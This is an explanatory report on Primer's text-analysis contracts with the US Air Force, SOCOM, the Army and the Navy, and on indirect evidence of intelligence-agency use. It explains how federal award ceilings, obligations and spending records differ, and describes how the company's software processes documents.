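# Primer AI's contracts with the US Air Force, Special Operations Command and intelligence agencies

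## What Primer is and how the US government buys its software

Primer is an American software company that sells text-analysis tools to military and intelligence organisations. Analysts use its programs to search, sort and summarise large volumes of reports, news and social media posts. The programs use natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language and now includes large language models. The company lists the US Air Force and US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the special forces of all the services, among its customers. It also seeks business from the intelligence community, which comprises the agencies and military offices, such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, that collect and analyse intelligence. Most public information about this work comes from Primer itself.

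Sean Gourley founded Primer in 2015, and at first the company sought business well beyond government. Popular Science's *How artificial intelligence could help spies do their jobs* named Walmart and a sovereign wealth fund in Singapore among Primer's partners. National security later became the company's fastest-growing sector, according to Primer (2020), which said the company had opened a Washington office the year before to support that work. It also said that more than 15 percent of employees had worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence community.

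In June 2023 Primer raised $69 million in a Series D, a late-stage round of venture capital. The New York firm Addition led the round, VentureBeat reported, and the U.S. Innovative Technology Fund, the investment firm of the former film producer Thomas Tull, took part. In-Q-Tel, the non-profit that invests for the intelligence agencies, had backed Primer earlier. At the same time as the Series D, Primer announced that Sean Moriarty, who had run Ticketmaster and the media company Leaf Group, was replacing Gourley as chief executive. Moriarty still leads the company.

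Primer's board now includes Addition's founder, the managing partner of Tull's fund, Moriarty, and Clay Hutmacher, a retired Army major general. The company also lists a federal advisory board of eight former officials, including a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, a former deputy commander of SOCOM and two former senior CIA officers. These names show which customers Primer is after, but they are weak evidence of what any agency has bought.

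Primer has a subsidiary for government work, Primer Federal Inc. The entry *PRIMER FEDERAL INC* in Sweetspot's commercial directory of contractors gives its location as Arlington, Virginia.

### The reading problem

Primer's software is meant for analysts who receive more text than they can read. In *The Future of Analysis*, Gartin (2019), a senior CIA official with three decades in the field, summed up much of the job as "read stuff, write stuff". Gartin thought the rapid growth of data had made that job more complex, though it could also make some assessments more accurate.

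Primer's *How Emerging AI Technologies Can Help Us Think 'Smarter'* (2019) says that intelligence and military staff spend more than a third of the working day on incoming cables. The volume of material grows during a crisis. By the same account, analysts faced more than 6,600 news articles and tens of thousands of videos and social media posts in the 48 hours after the 2017 London Bridge attack. Staff also have captured material to review. General Raymond Thomas, then SOCOM's commander, put the amount captured in 2017 at 127 terabytes, compared with 2.7 terabytes from the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden.

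Primer's best-known claim is that the average US intelligence analyst had to read 20,000 words a day in 1995 and 200,000 in 2016, and would have to read more than 2,000,000 by 2025. At 250 words a minute, a normal pace for an adult, 20,000 words take an hour and 20 minutes to read, and 200,000 take 13 hours and 20 minutes. The 2025 amount would take more than 133 hours, or over five and a half days of nonstop reading.

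A third of an eight-hour day is 160 minutes, enough to read 40,000 words at 250 words a minute. If both of Primer's claims hold, an analyst in 2016 read about a fifth of the required 200,000 words a day.

Primer gave no source for the numbers in 2020. In an undated blog post on disinformation, it credited a study published by TechCrunch, the technology news site, and dated the tenfold rise to 2015 instead of 2016. Primer's *How Machine Learning Impacts National Security* gives a third version, in which the study looked at analysts who covered "mid-tier" countries such as Paraguay. Neither the TechCrunch article nor the study behind it has been found.

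The figures describe an analyst who followed Paraguay, which gets little coverage, so they don't represent the average analyst. Someone working on Russia or China would probably have had more to read. The figures also come second-hand from a company with a product to sell, so they are best taken as a rough measure of how much text existed on one such country.

The 2025 number was a forecast. Primer's *Smarter Search, Better Intelligence* (2025) counted documents instead, estimating that the pool of classified documents grows by 50 million a year and that an analyst responsible for Ukraine might find hundreds of them in the morning's traffic. Open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on public material such as news and social media, adds an even larger volume. If the analyst received 500 classified documents of 1,000 words each, that would be half a million words before any OSINT, so the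 forecast may not have been absurd for a country at war. The document length is a guess, since Primer gave no word count.

Others agree on the trend, though not necessarily on the figures. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, from May 2026, argues that the intelligence community wrote its standards for analysts when information was scarce, and that it no longer is. Its example is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which by 2023 was taking in 70,000 new data points a second. Data points are not equivalent to pages, though, and most of these would be of no use to a program that reads text.

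Primer now offers three products to help with this load. Primer Enterprise is for large collections of documents. An agency loads its own reports along with open-source material, and Primer says the software turns them into findings that an analyst can trace back to their sources. Primer Command watches news and social media for emerging events and shifting narratives. Primer API lets an agency or another contractor build the same functions into its own systems. Older announcements use the name Primer Delta for a document-sorting tool that the company launched in April 2023. Primer no longer lists Delta as a product, and Enterprise serves the same purpose.

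### How a small software firm gets paid

A company like Primer can reach a federal customer by several routes, and each leaves a different trace in public records.

The usual way in for a young firm is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme for companies with no more than 500 employees. It has three phases:

- **Phase I** pays for a feasibility study, usually lasting six months to a year. The guideline maximum has recently stood a little above $300,000, and the Air Force has often paid less than $100,000.
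- **Phase II** pays for development, usually over about two years. The guideline maximum is a little above $2 million, and an agency that wants to go higher needs approval from the Small Business Administration, which oversees the programme.
- **Phase III** carries no SBIR money. An agency that wants to use the product, or to develop it further, pays from its ordinary budget. The programme sets no limit on the sum, and the agency can skip a new competition because the firm has already competed in the earlier phases.

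A Phase I award is therefore weak evidence that anyone will use the software. A Phase III award is much better evidence, because the agency has to spend money it could have used for something else. The Air Force also made the early phases easier to enter in 2018, when it began to offer "Special" SBIR topics with faster procedures and a wider range of eligible proposals. These topics suit a company that wants to adapt an existing commercial product.

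Larger purchases often go through an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract (IDIQ), in which an agency settles terms with one or more companies and may later place orders under them. The ceiling is the most that the agency may spend under the contract, often across every company that holds a place on it, and is never a promise of payment. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to a contractor under an award. Press coverage tends to report the ceiling, which is the larger figure.

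A contract's ceiling can be far higher than the amount a firm receives. In a hypothetical case, the Air Force signs an IDIQ with 20 software firms, with a shared ceiling of $100 million over five years. One firm accurately announces that it has won a place on a $100 million contract. In the first year, the Air Force places a single order with that firm, for a licence that would cost $600,000 over three years, and commits only the first year's $200,000. It then lets the licence lapse, so the firm has received 0.2% of the $100 million it announced. The other 19 firms may have received more, or almost nothing.

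In real contracts, the gap between the ceiling and the money initially committed can be even wider. NAVFAC, the Navy's engineering command, awarded an IDIQ worth up to $30 million to Schmidt-PRIME Group, a Florida firm with no connection to Primer. At the time of the award, the command committed $5,000 to meet the contract's guaranteed minimum.

The government's database lists these amounts separately. The General Services Administration (GSA) offers one search field for the dollars obligated and another for the "ultimate contract value", which is the most the government could pay if it takes up all its options. For the invented order above, the first field would show $200,000 and the second $600,000. Obligations can also be negative, when an agency takes back money it had committed earlier, so a company's total may fall after the press has reported it.

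Some sales never appear under the software company's name. In a subcontract, a larger contractor wins the award and pays the software company for part of the work. A reseller buys software licences and supplies them to the agency through a contract it already holds. In both cases, the main award record names the other company and may not show the software company's share.

Finally, agencies can browse government marketplaces for products that have passed some form of review. According to Primer's *Newsroom*, the company gained "Awardable" status in 2023 in Tradewinds, a marketplace run by the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office. It joined the Amazon Web Services (AWS) marketplace for the intelligence community in 2024, and in 2025 its platform became available in the AWS Secret Region, the part of Amazon's cloud that handles data up to the secret level. A listing makes a purchase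 quicker but doesn't mean that an agency has bought the product, and "Awardable" is easy to misread as "awarded".

### What public spending records leave out

Anyone can look up federal awards on USAspending.gov, which is the best check on a company's announcements of unclassified contracts. But it has gaps, including several in the areas where Primer does business.

One is that Defense Department contracts appear only after 90 days, according to the site's guide, *About the Data* (2025), while most federal contracts appear within about five days. A search in early December will miss anything the Air Force or SOCOM signed after early September. The underlying database has newer entries, but GSA opens them only to Defense Department users.

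Secrecy leaves a bigger gap in the public database, because federal procurement rules let an agency leave out an award if reporting it would compromise national security. The guide also lists the Intelligence Community Management Account, a budget account that pays for coordinating the intelligence agencies, among the bodies that do not report to the site. A search for a CIA contract with Primer should therefore return nothing whether or not such a contract exists.

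Subcontracts of $30,000 or more are public in principle, because the main contractor has to report them. But agencies differ widely in how closely they check these reports, and *About the Data* warns of late reports, missing values and, above all, duplicates. Contractors often resubmitted their whole list of subcontracts each month, so the recorded total sometimes exceeded the value of the main award. New controls in March 2025 should prevent this for later entries, but the older ones, which cover most of Primer's history, still need to be used with care.

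Even a complete record may not show what an agency bought, because some of the short descriptions officials write for each award contain only administrative codes or no meaningful information. Payment data are also incomplete, because agencies did not have to report payments for most awards before fiscal year 2022. Obligations are therefore the more reliable figure for the years when Primer was entering the market.

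The company has called itself Primer, Primer AI and Primer Technologies, and its Arlington subsidiary is registered as a contractor under the name Primer Federal Inc. A search for one of these names can miss awards filed under another.

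## Awards from the Air Force, SOCOM and other services

On 1 October 2020, Primer announced an SBIR Phase II contract from the Air Force and SOCOM to develop two pieces of software. One would identify suspected disinformation and assess whether it was true. The other would be a live dashboard to help commanders follow events. Primer aimed to finish initial development within 12 months.

The disinformation tool first had to extract claims, which are statements in an article or post that assert a fact. Primer said that machine learning had never been able to do this effectively, and that its researchers had now found a way. The dashboard would collect all the data relevant to an event, look for trends and patterns, and show the results on one screen. Primer said this work typically took dozens of analysts in a security operations centre.

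The announcement described the contract only as "multi-million dollar". Taken literally, that means at least $2 million, which is high for a Phase II award. The total may include money from both customers, or options the government could exercise later.

Two Primer sales sheets from 2022 suggest that the company delivered something. In a capabilities statement, Primer named SOCOM and the Air Force as customers for disinformation detection. *Analyze Your World Faster* (2022) offers a disinformation toolkit and Primer Command, a product for following live events. These products match the two halves of the contract, and Primer also showed *Wired* a tool made for SOCOM. But neither sheet mentions the contract, and a military command that paid for development would count as a customer even if nobody there used the result.

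The toolkit also seems to do less than the tool Primer promised in 2020, which the company said would assess the "veracity" of suspected disinformation. The 2022 toolkit identified new claims that were gaining traction, the groups spreading them and the audiences those groups were targeting. An analyst could use that as an early warning, but would still have to work out whether a claim was true. It is unclear whether either customer followed up with a Phase III award.

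### The COVID-19 contract

The same autumn, Nextgov's *Air Force Turns to Machine Learning to Fight COVID-19 Disinformation* reported that the Air Force had awarded Primer $1 million, also under SBIR Phase II, for 12 months of work on false stories about the pandemic. Primer would extend a platform, which it said the Defense Department already used, to detect bots and machine-written text and to analyse the claims in a document. It would also build a classifier that sorted documents into ten categories, such as employment and elections, to help show what the pandemic was affecting.

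Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who was then a vice president at Primer, said an air force would want this because misleading reports about outbreaks could give its analysts and planners a false picture of conditions around the world. He also said false claims about shortages of medical equipment could disrupt supply chains.

The COVID-19 work was almost certainly a separate contract, because the sums differ and only the Air Force is named as the customer. Nextgov also wrote that the work would build on what Primer was already developing with the Air Force and SOCOM.

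A spending record probably shows the same contract. COVID Stimulus Watch's *Individual Entry* for Primer Technologies, the parent company, lists a Defense Department contract dated 1 July 2020, with $996,695 of pandemic relief money. That amount rounds to $1 million, and a 12-month term starting that day would end on 30 June 2021, the last day of the quarter in which Primer promised delivery. The match is still an inference, because the entry describes the work only as applied research, and Nextgov called the award recent when this contract was three months old. The full contract may have been worth more, since the figure covers only emergency funding.

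### A place on a $950 million contract

The largest figure associated with Primer, $950 million, comes from an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). The Air Force gave Primer Federal and 22 other firms places on the contract on 18 March 2022, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Mar. 18, 2022*. ABMS is a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services through a secure data network.

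Primer's contract, FA8612-22-D-0190, gave it the right to compete for later orders. The company put the $950 million ceiling in the headline of its announcement, but explained in the first sentence that it would "compete for orders" under that ceiling.

The Air Force planned to hold competitions as often as every four months, timed around exercises it called onramps. Firms would show what their products could do, and the Air Force could then develop a product further, change it, drop it or, if a commander asked, put it straight into use. Bill Greenwalt, a defence industry expert, told Breaking Defense that an order would take a few weeks to process, while most defence contracts took an average of two years to negotiate.

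Air Force Reserve Command's *More companies enter ABMS innovation pipeline* describes an exercise planned for 2020, in which ABMS would connect ships, submarines, ground troops, aircraft and commercial satellites to shoot down simulated bombers and cruise missiles. Primer was offering to automate the services' work with text, which looks like a small part of the programme.

Official accounts differ on whether the firms share the $950 million. In 2020 an Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense that each vendor had its own $950 million limit. Air Force Reserve Command also says that each vendor can receive between $1,000 and $950 million. The limits for the 28 firms in the first group added up to about $27 billion, while the approved budget for ABMS was $3.3 billion over five years.

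The per-vendor reading also fits the records from the day Primer joined. CFD Research won its place that day, and the U.S. Air Force's *Broad Agency Announcement for Advanced Battle Management Systems (ABMS)* (2022) lists the full $950 million as the value of that one firm's contract. Cooper (2023) reported in GovConWire that 13 more firms had joined in July 2023, but the award notice reproduced by OrangeSlices AI gives them a "combined ceiling" of $950 million.

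Inside Defense reported that the programme kept adding companies until nearly 250 held places. If each had its own $950 million ceiling, the ceilings would total almost $240 billion, about 70 times the programme's five-year budget.

The money the Air Force has committed is far smaller. HigherGov's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, an undated page in a commercial contracts database, puts obligations at $262.1 million across all the firms. That would average a little over $1 million each for 250 firms, but the amounts vary widely. According to HigherGov, SciTec, a New Jersey firm that joined on the same day as Primer, had $16.0 million obligated on a single order that drew nine bids. HigherGov's *FA861220D0038*, the record for a place now held by IBM, lists obligations of $3,800 after more than five years.

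If the ceiling is shared, only about $11 million may be left for new orders. HigherGov estimates that existing orders could be worth $938.7 million if the Air Force exercises every option.

### Matching the announcements to the spending records

No order to Primer under ABMS has come to light, but its Air Force obligations set a rough upper limit on what it could have earned there. Sweetspot gives these totals for Primer Federal as of May 2026:

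| Department | Awards | Obligated | Known awards that may be included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 5 | $2,651,414 | Joint contract with SOCOM; any ABMS orders |
| Navy | 2 | $2,522,311 | None identified |
| Army | 2 | $2,049,821 | SBIR Phase I and Phase II contracts |
| Total | 9 | $7,223,547 | |

The directory doesn't itemise the nine awards, so matching them to announcements takes some guesswork. Primer Federal holds the place on the ABMS contract, and any orders should appear under its name. Even if all the Air Force money had come through ABMS, it would be 0.28% of the contract's $950 million ceiling.

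The true share is probably lower, because the joint contract with SOCOM may be among the five Air Force awards. If it is, and the government paid at least $2 million on it, the other four awards total no more than about $650,000. That would be plausible if several were Phase I studies. Alternatively, the joint contract may have gone to the parent company, as the COVID-19 money did. Primer Federal had registered as a contractor in October 2019, a year before the announcement, so either company could have signed the contract.

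Sweetspot lists no award to Primer Federal under SOCOM's own name. The directory shows only "top agencies", which could leave out a small customer, but the three departments listed account for all nine awards and, to within a dollar, their total value. The most likely explanation is that the Air Force handled the joint contract for both of them. Primer's announcement ended with a note about the Air Force's SBIR programme but had no similar note about SOCOM.

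#### The Army and the Navy

Primer Federal's first award from the U.S. Army appears to have been a Phase I contract worth up to $150,000. It was one of 39 that the Army awarded from 420 proposals in its first open call for small firms' ideas on artificial intelligence and machine learning. The call covered work ranging from language processing to data labelling, and the Army did not say what each company had proposed.

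If that contract paid the full $150,000, the second Army award must be worth $1,899,821. That fits a lead to a May 2024 Army SBIR Phase II contract, W5170124C0152, worth about $1.9 million. The contract is unconfirmed, but the matching amounts make it quite believable. It would mean that the Army liked the feasibility study enough to pay for development, though not that it has committed to using the result.

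The Navy awards total almost as much as the Air Force's five, but the work they covered and their dates are unknown. They average $1.26 million, so at least one was far larger than a normal Phase I award. That award could have paid for Phase II development or an ordinary software purchase. The customer may have been the Marine Corps, which is part of the Department of the Navy.

#### How much money this is

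Primer Federal's total of $7,223,547 is only 0.76% of the $950 million ABMS ceiling, so the ceiling has little to do with Primer's revenue. Even this percentage favours Primer, because the total includes money from three departments while the ceiling is for one Air Force contract. It is also a poor measure of how well Primer has done, because the average ABMS firm received only about 0.1% of the ceiling through the programme.

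Other firms' headline figures need the same care. SOCOM awarded Yurts Technologies, a startup, a contract worth up to $16 million to bring large language models into the command's decision-making, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Special Operations Command Awards AI Integration Contract to Yurts Technologies*. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI $500 million to help it sift data and make decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Neither article gives the amount obligated. Ranking the awards by headline value would plainly be wrong, because it would put Primer's place on ABMS at almost twice the value of Scale AI's deal. The growth of Scale AI's deal is more informative. The original agreement, in September 2025, was for $100 million, and a company executive said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits"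 of it. Measured by obligations, SciTec's single ABMS order is worth more than twice what Primer Federal has received from all three departments.

Sweetspot's total probably understates what the whole company has earned because it covers only Primer Federal. Adding the $996,695 that went to Primer Technologies should bring the total to about $8.2 million. If the joint contract with SOCOM also went to the parent and paid at least $2 million, the total would exceed $10 million. Purchases through resellers and any classified contracts would add to that. The directory lists no subcontracts for Primer Federal, though subcontract records are incomplete.

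Neither the nine awards nor the two ordering contracts that Sweetspot lists for Primer Federal were still active in May 2026. One of the ordering contracts is presumably Primer's place on ABMS. The original term of the ABMS contract ended on 28 May 2025. The Air Force has extended IBM's place to May 2030, but Primer's may have lapsed. The services may have stopped buying from Primer Federal when these contracts ran out, or kept buying through the parent company or a reseller, or under contracts too sensitive to publish.

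## Signs of work for the intelligence agencies

No intelligence agency appears to have publicly confirmed a contract with Primer, and no value for one is public. A web search for awards from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency returns none, and Primer's website announcements from September 2022 to August 2025 don't mention any. Those announcements cover new advisers and marketplace listings, so Primer would probably have mentioned a CIA contract if it had one and was free to say so. But intelligence agencies often forbid contractors to name them, so the lack of an announcement is hard to interpret.

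The remaining evidence is indirect. It ranges in strength from signs merely that agencies could buy the software to a claim that, if true, would mean officials had allowed it onto a top-secret network.

### Marketplaces and resellers

Primer got its "Awardable" status in the Pentagon's Tradewinds marketplace in November 2023 by submitting a pitch video, which assessors scored. A Defense Department buyer who likes the video can award Primer a contract without holding another competition. Primer said the video presented practical uses of Delta, its document-sorting tool, but only government customers can watch it. The DIA and several other intelligence agencies could buy this way because they are part of the Defense Department. The status shows that assessors rated the pitch well, but it isn't evidence that an agency has tried the software on its own reports.

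Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence community is closer to the agencies' daily work. According to Tucci's *AWS Marketplace now available in the AWS Secret Region*, it opened in 2016, and agencies use it to find, test, buy and deploy software that runs on Amazon's cloud. Primer (2024) announced that it had joined the marketplace with Delta Lite, a version of Delta built for the cloud. A year later, Primer (2025) announced that it had released its platform in the AWS Secret Region, which is not connected to the internet. Moriarty, the chief executive, said "more agencies" would now get access but did not name any.

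Amazon tests every product in the Secret Region before listing it there, so the release is decent evidence that Primer's software works on a closed network. The region's marketplace opened with 170 products from 30 vendors, so many others have passed the same test.

The government also has to check these vendors for foreign ownership and influence, but only before they start work on a classified contract, so a listing doesn't show that Primer has passed this check. The check could matter for Primer because a sovereign fund of the United Arab Emirates had invested heavily in it, as the journalist Jonathan Guyer reported in *His 'Invaluable' Perspective Was Worth $100K* (2021).

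Primer and Carahsoft, a large reseller of technology to governments, announced a partnership on 27 June 2023, according to Intelligence Community News. Carahsoft already holds contracts with many agencies, so an agency could order Primer's software without negotiating with Primer. Primer also offers its products through existing Army and NASA purchasing contracts, according to the company's *Our partners*. None of these arrangements commits an agency to buy anything, but sales through a reseller could help explain the lack of a visible contract.

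### In-Q-Tel's investment

On 24 October 2017, Primer announced a "strategic investment agreement" with In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' non-profit investor. The announcement, which In-Q-Tel (2017) also published, did not include the sum or the name of any agency.

In-Q-Tel mainly wants a product that its government customers can use, whereas a normal venture capital firm hopes to sell its stake at a profit. Charlie Greenbacker, then In-Q-Tel's technical lead for AI, told Patrick Tucker (2017) that it applies "a little bit of pressure at the right spot" to influence what a company develops. He estimated that In-Q-Tel usually supplies about one in every 15 dollars a startup has. Primer had raised $14.7 million by then, according to *AI Startup Raises Millions to Digest Intel for Spies, Financiers and Walmart* (Hackett, 2017). Greenbacker's estimate would put In-Q-Tel's share at about $1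 million, though the real figure could be quite different.

In-Q-Tel often combines an investment with a second agreement, under which the company it funds adapts its product for the agencies or gives them access to it. The machine-learning company DataRobot announced such a deal in *In-Q-Tel* (2018). Primer mentioned only an investment agreement in its announcement, although it promised in the subtitle to bring AI tools to "government agency analysts".

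In-Q-Tel signs both kinds of agreement and pays the company, so neither is an agency contract. No agency promises to buy the product afterwards, and one might try the software through In-Q-Tel and then drop it. The user may not even be an intelligence agency, because In-Q-Tel also works with military organisations. These include an Army weapons centre in New Jersey, according to the U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation*.

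Some evidence suggests that the deal led to some use. Hackett counted US spy agencies among Primer's early customers in 2017. Gourley, who then ran Primer, claimed not to know which agencies they were, because In-Q-Tel managed the relationship. That is odd for a chief executive to say about customers, but it fits how In-Q-Tel works. Tucker described the tool as "useful for" the CIA's analysis directorate, which does not establish that the directorate used it.

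Four years later Guyer called In-Q-Tel a customer of Primer as well as an investor. If so, it was also buying Primer's software, presumably on behalf of one or more agencies. Neither Hackett nor Guyer named an agency or gave a contract value, but their reports are better evidence than a marketplace listing because they describe customers rather than products for sale.

### Permission to run on government networks

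In September 2023 Primer (2023) announced that Delta would be authorized at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Defense Department's security standard for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Delta would get the authorization through FedStart, a service from the data company Palantir. FedStart lets other firms run their products in a computing environment the government has already approved, which spares them much of the work of getting their own approval.

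FedStart is open to companies with very different products. Google Cloud, for example, announced that agencies would be able to use Anthropic's Claude through it. Primer's place on FedStart is therefore weak evidence of who its customers are, and IL5 doesn't cover classified intelligence. Primer may need a further step to access an agency's own data. Its *Secure, Scalable AI for Government* explains that a second Palantir service, Mission Manager, can connect Primer's tools to data in Palantir's Foundry software, but only where the government has approved it.

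Primer's 2023 announcement referred to "Primer's FedRAMP certification", meaning approval under the federal security programme for cloud services. Its partners page now has the heading "FedRAMP IL5 authorized", but Primer adds underneath that the FedRAMP assessment "is pending". The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, because the 2023 announcement was about Delta inside Palantir's environment and the partners page is about Primer Enterprise. Even so, a reader who saw only the headings would think Primer had finished a process that it hasn't.

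The IL5 claim is plausible, but it too comes from Primer. In *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS*, the Air Force announced that another AI company, Via Science, had received IL5 approval for a tool that analyses data on energy use at military bases. No similar government announcement about Primer has been found.

Primer's most important claim about access is that it "has an ATO on JWICS", the government's network for top-secret intelligence. The company makes this claim in an undated datasheet, *Trusted, reliable AI for the world's most critical organizations*. An ATO, or authorization to operate, is official permission to run software on a given network. A government official grants it after reviewing the software's security and accepting the remaining risk.

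A confirmed ATO would be good evidence that at least one organisation meant to use Primer on top-secret material, since officials have little reason to grant one for software that nobody wants. It wouldn't show which organisation that was, whether it paid or whether it still uses the software. An ATO can cover a trial, and many expire after a few years. Military commands use JWICS too, so the organisation could have been SOCOM.

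The datasheet dates from September 2024 or later, because it lists as advisers Collin Green and Daniel Simpson, who joined that month, according to Intelligence Community News' *Primer expands federal advisory board*. It doesn't date the ATO or name the product or the office that approved it. In the same sentence, Primer credits Palantir's platform with meeting the IL5 requirements. If the JWICS permission also depends on that platform, Primer may have got it largely because of Palantir's standing with the agencies. In a blog post, Primer (2025) again said it had clearances and ATOs for classified environments, but didn't mention JWICS.

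### The claim that agencies have deployed the software

In the same datasheet, Primer says that the Army, the Air Force, the "Intelligence Community" and Fortune 100 companies have deployed its software. Spending records show Army and Air Force awards to Primer, although those awards may have paid for development rather than use. No public record supports the claim about the intelligence community.

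The Army and the Air Force have their own intelligence branches, which belong to the intelligence community. The claim would therefore be true if a single Air Force intelligence unit used the software, even if the CIA had never used it.

Some people with inside knowledge have endorsed Primer, but few are independent of it. On Primer's partners page, Stephen Townsend, a retired general who advises the company, urges Defense Department leaders to adopt AI tools "in use by the IC and SOF" (the intelligence community and special operations forces). No former official comes closer to confirming that intelligence agencies use Primer, though Townsend doesn't name the company in that sentence. On the same page, Wayne McCool, once a senior manager of analysis at the CIA, calls Primer a "trusted AI partner" without saying that the CIA used it. A Primer speaker said on a Janes podcast that the company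 had "deepened its partnership" with the intelligence community in the four years after In-Q-Tel invested.

Primer's hiring is stronger evidence than the endorsements. Guyer found that in 2021 the company was advertising for engineers with security clearances to work with "intelligence and military customers". Such engineers are expensive and hard to find, and a startup would be unlikely to seek them unless it had classified work or a firm prospect of it.

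The CIA wants AI for its analysts. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytics platforms to help with basic tasks, and that it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). But Primer has much larger rivals for this kind of work. The Pentagon has certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026).

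Some part of the intelligence community has probably used Primer's software. The main evidence is In-Q-Tel's role and the reporting from 2017. It is much less clear that any agency has used the software widely.

### Former officials as advisers and directors

Primer has recruited former senior officials from the organisations it wants as customers. It announced the first two in its *National Security Experts Sue Gordon and Brett McGurk Join Forces* (2020) and the next two in its *Former USSOCOM Commander and Former Top Air Force Intelligence Officer* (2020). Bob Ashley, whom Primer (2024) named as an adviser, led the DIA from 2017 to 2020, according to the Afghanistan War Commission's *Robert Ashley*.

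| Name | Role at Primer | Main former posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sue Gordon | Strategic adviser, from April 2020 | Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, 2017–2019; deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, 2015–2017; earlier a CIA executive |
| Brett McGurk | Board director, from April 2020 until he joined the White House in January 2021 | Presidential envoy to the coalition against ISIS, 2015–2018 |
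| Tony Thomas | Advisory board, from October 2020 | Commander of SOCOM |
| Dash Jamieson | Advisory board, from October 2020 | Air Force deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance |
| Bob Ashley | Adviser, from April 2024 | Director of the DIA, 2017–2020 |

Primer has good practical reasons to hire such people. Engineers in San Francisco can't easily find out how analysts handle secret reports, or what an agency needs to see before it allows new software onto its network. Thomas, who had also commanded the secretive Joint Special Operations Command, said that "our biggest enemy was information overload" in both commands. Someone with that experience could tell Primer which features would help in real use rather than just look good in a demonstration.

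Former officials also know the people who make buying decisions, which has drawn criticism. Guyer, whose article focused on Primer, argued that the company needed "government fixers" to grow, and that hiring McGurk was an example of how former officials advance corporate agendas while holding other roles that influence policy. McGurk praised Primer's "awesome technology" on Twitter in May 2020, and that October the company won its largest public Defense Department contract up to then. McGurk earned $100,000 from the board seat through options that Primer bought back.

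A White House spokesperson told Guyer that McGurk considered Primer a good product, that the Emirati fund had invested before he joined, and that he hadn't contacted foreign governments for the company. Guyer offered no evidence that McGurk had affected the contract. In 2025 McGurk became a venture partner at Lux Capital, according to Jewish Insider's *Biden Mideast advisor Brett McGurk moves to VC, joins Lux Capital* (2025). Lux was one of Primer's early investors.

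The timing of the other two appointments in 2020 is more awkward. Primer announced Thomas and Jamieson on 1 October, the same day as its joint contract from SOCOM and the Air Force. Thomas had commanded SOCOM, and Jamieson had been the Air Force's senior intelligence officer. Both had retired, and the customers must have chosen Primer before it could announce the contract. But it isn't public when Primer first approached them, or whether they had contact with their old colleagues about the award. The most natural explanation is that Primer held the news so it could announce everything together.

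Toh and Ayoub make a broader criticism of defence AI firms. They argue that industry leaders have growing influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake. Their main examples are Palantir and Anduril, a maker of military drones, both far bigger than Primer. Palantir's defence revenue in fiscal year 2025 alone was $903 million, about 125 times the $7.2 million in obligations that Sweetspot lists for Primer Federal. If Primer hired its advisers to win large contracts, they have had little visible success, though that total would not include any classified awards.

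## What the software does for analysts and how well it has been shown to work

When an agency loads a document, Primer's software breaks it into labelled pieces. When an analyst later asks a question, the software uses those pieces to find and summarise the relevant documents. Primer's *Our technology* gives the fullest account of the current version.

### From raw reports to a summary

The agency first loads reports, news, social media posts or audio into the software, which cleans up any audio, converts the speech to text and translates it if necessary. In 2020 Primer said its programs worked in English, Russian and Chinese. In 2023 it claimed that Command handled over 100 languages, according to *How an AI company parsed misinformation early in Israel-Hamas war* (Demarest, 2023).

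The software then picks out more than 20 types of name, including people, places, weapons and dates, and records where each one appears in the text. It also works out which names refer to the same thing, so that "FBI" and "the Bureau" lead to a single profile.

Next it splits sentences into claims. In Primer's example, one sentence about drones on the US-Mexico border becomes five claims. The first covers the incidents and their dates, the next three each name a drone model, and the last covers "other drone models".

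Doing this work once, at loading, saves computing time, but a mistake then can affect every later search. If the software mistakes a commander's surname in a report for a town, a search for people may miss that report.

When an analyst types a question, the software searches by meaning, by keyword or both, and leaves out documents they aren't cleared to see. It can arrange the results as a timeline, map or network diagram. A large language model then writes a summary with links to the lines it used. Primer calls this product Enterprise on some of its pages, but has gone back to the older name, Delta, on newer ones such as *Our products*.

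#### Older and newer models

From 2020 to 2022 Primer relied mainly on models that each did one job. One was a modified version of XLNet, an earlier language model, which sorted nouns into people, places, organisations and everything else, according to The Batch's *Propaganda Watch*. More specialised models then worked on the results. Primer began selling such models to businesses as "NLP Engines" in July 2021, as Axios' *Text-reading AI will do your research for you* (2021) reported. These included one to work out whom "he" or "they" referred to and another to find claims that contradicted each other.

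Large language models let analysts ask a wider range of questions. John Bohannon, Primer's head of data science, told The Washington Times (2024) that analysts wanted answers that keyword searches couldn't give, such as all the arguments for and against a hypothesis. He said the company had been "stuck like everyone" until the new models arrived. Primer still uses specialised models for much of the labelling, partly because they cost less to run.

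The change brought a new kind of error. A model that labels names can get a label wrong, but it can't invent an event the way a model that writes prose can.

### What is left for the analyst

In 2020, Primer said its dashboard for SOCOM and the Air Force would "automate the work typically done by dozens of analysts". Commanders would see the result directly, so the software would in effect replace analysts, at least for this task. Gourley, then chief executive, went further in Defense One's *Can AI Detect Disinformation?* (2020), saying that disinformation was "not something that's going to be solved by humans".

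Bohannon was more modest, telling The Batch, "We are not making a truth detector." He called the system a "sensor array" that would let analysts see patterns too large for a person to take in.

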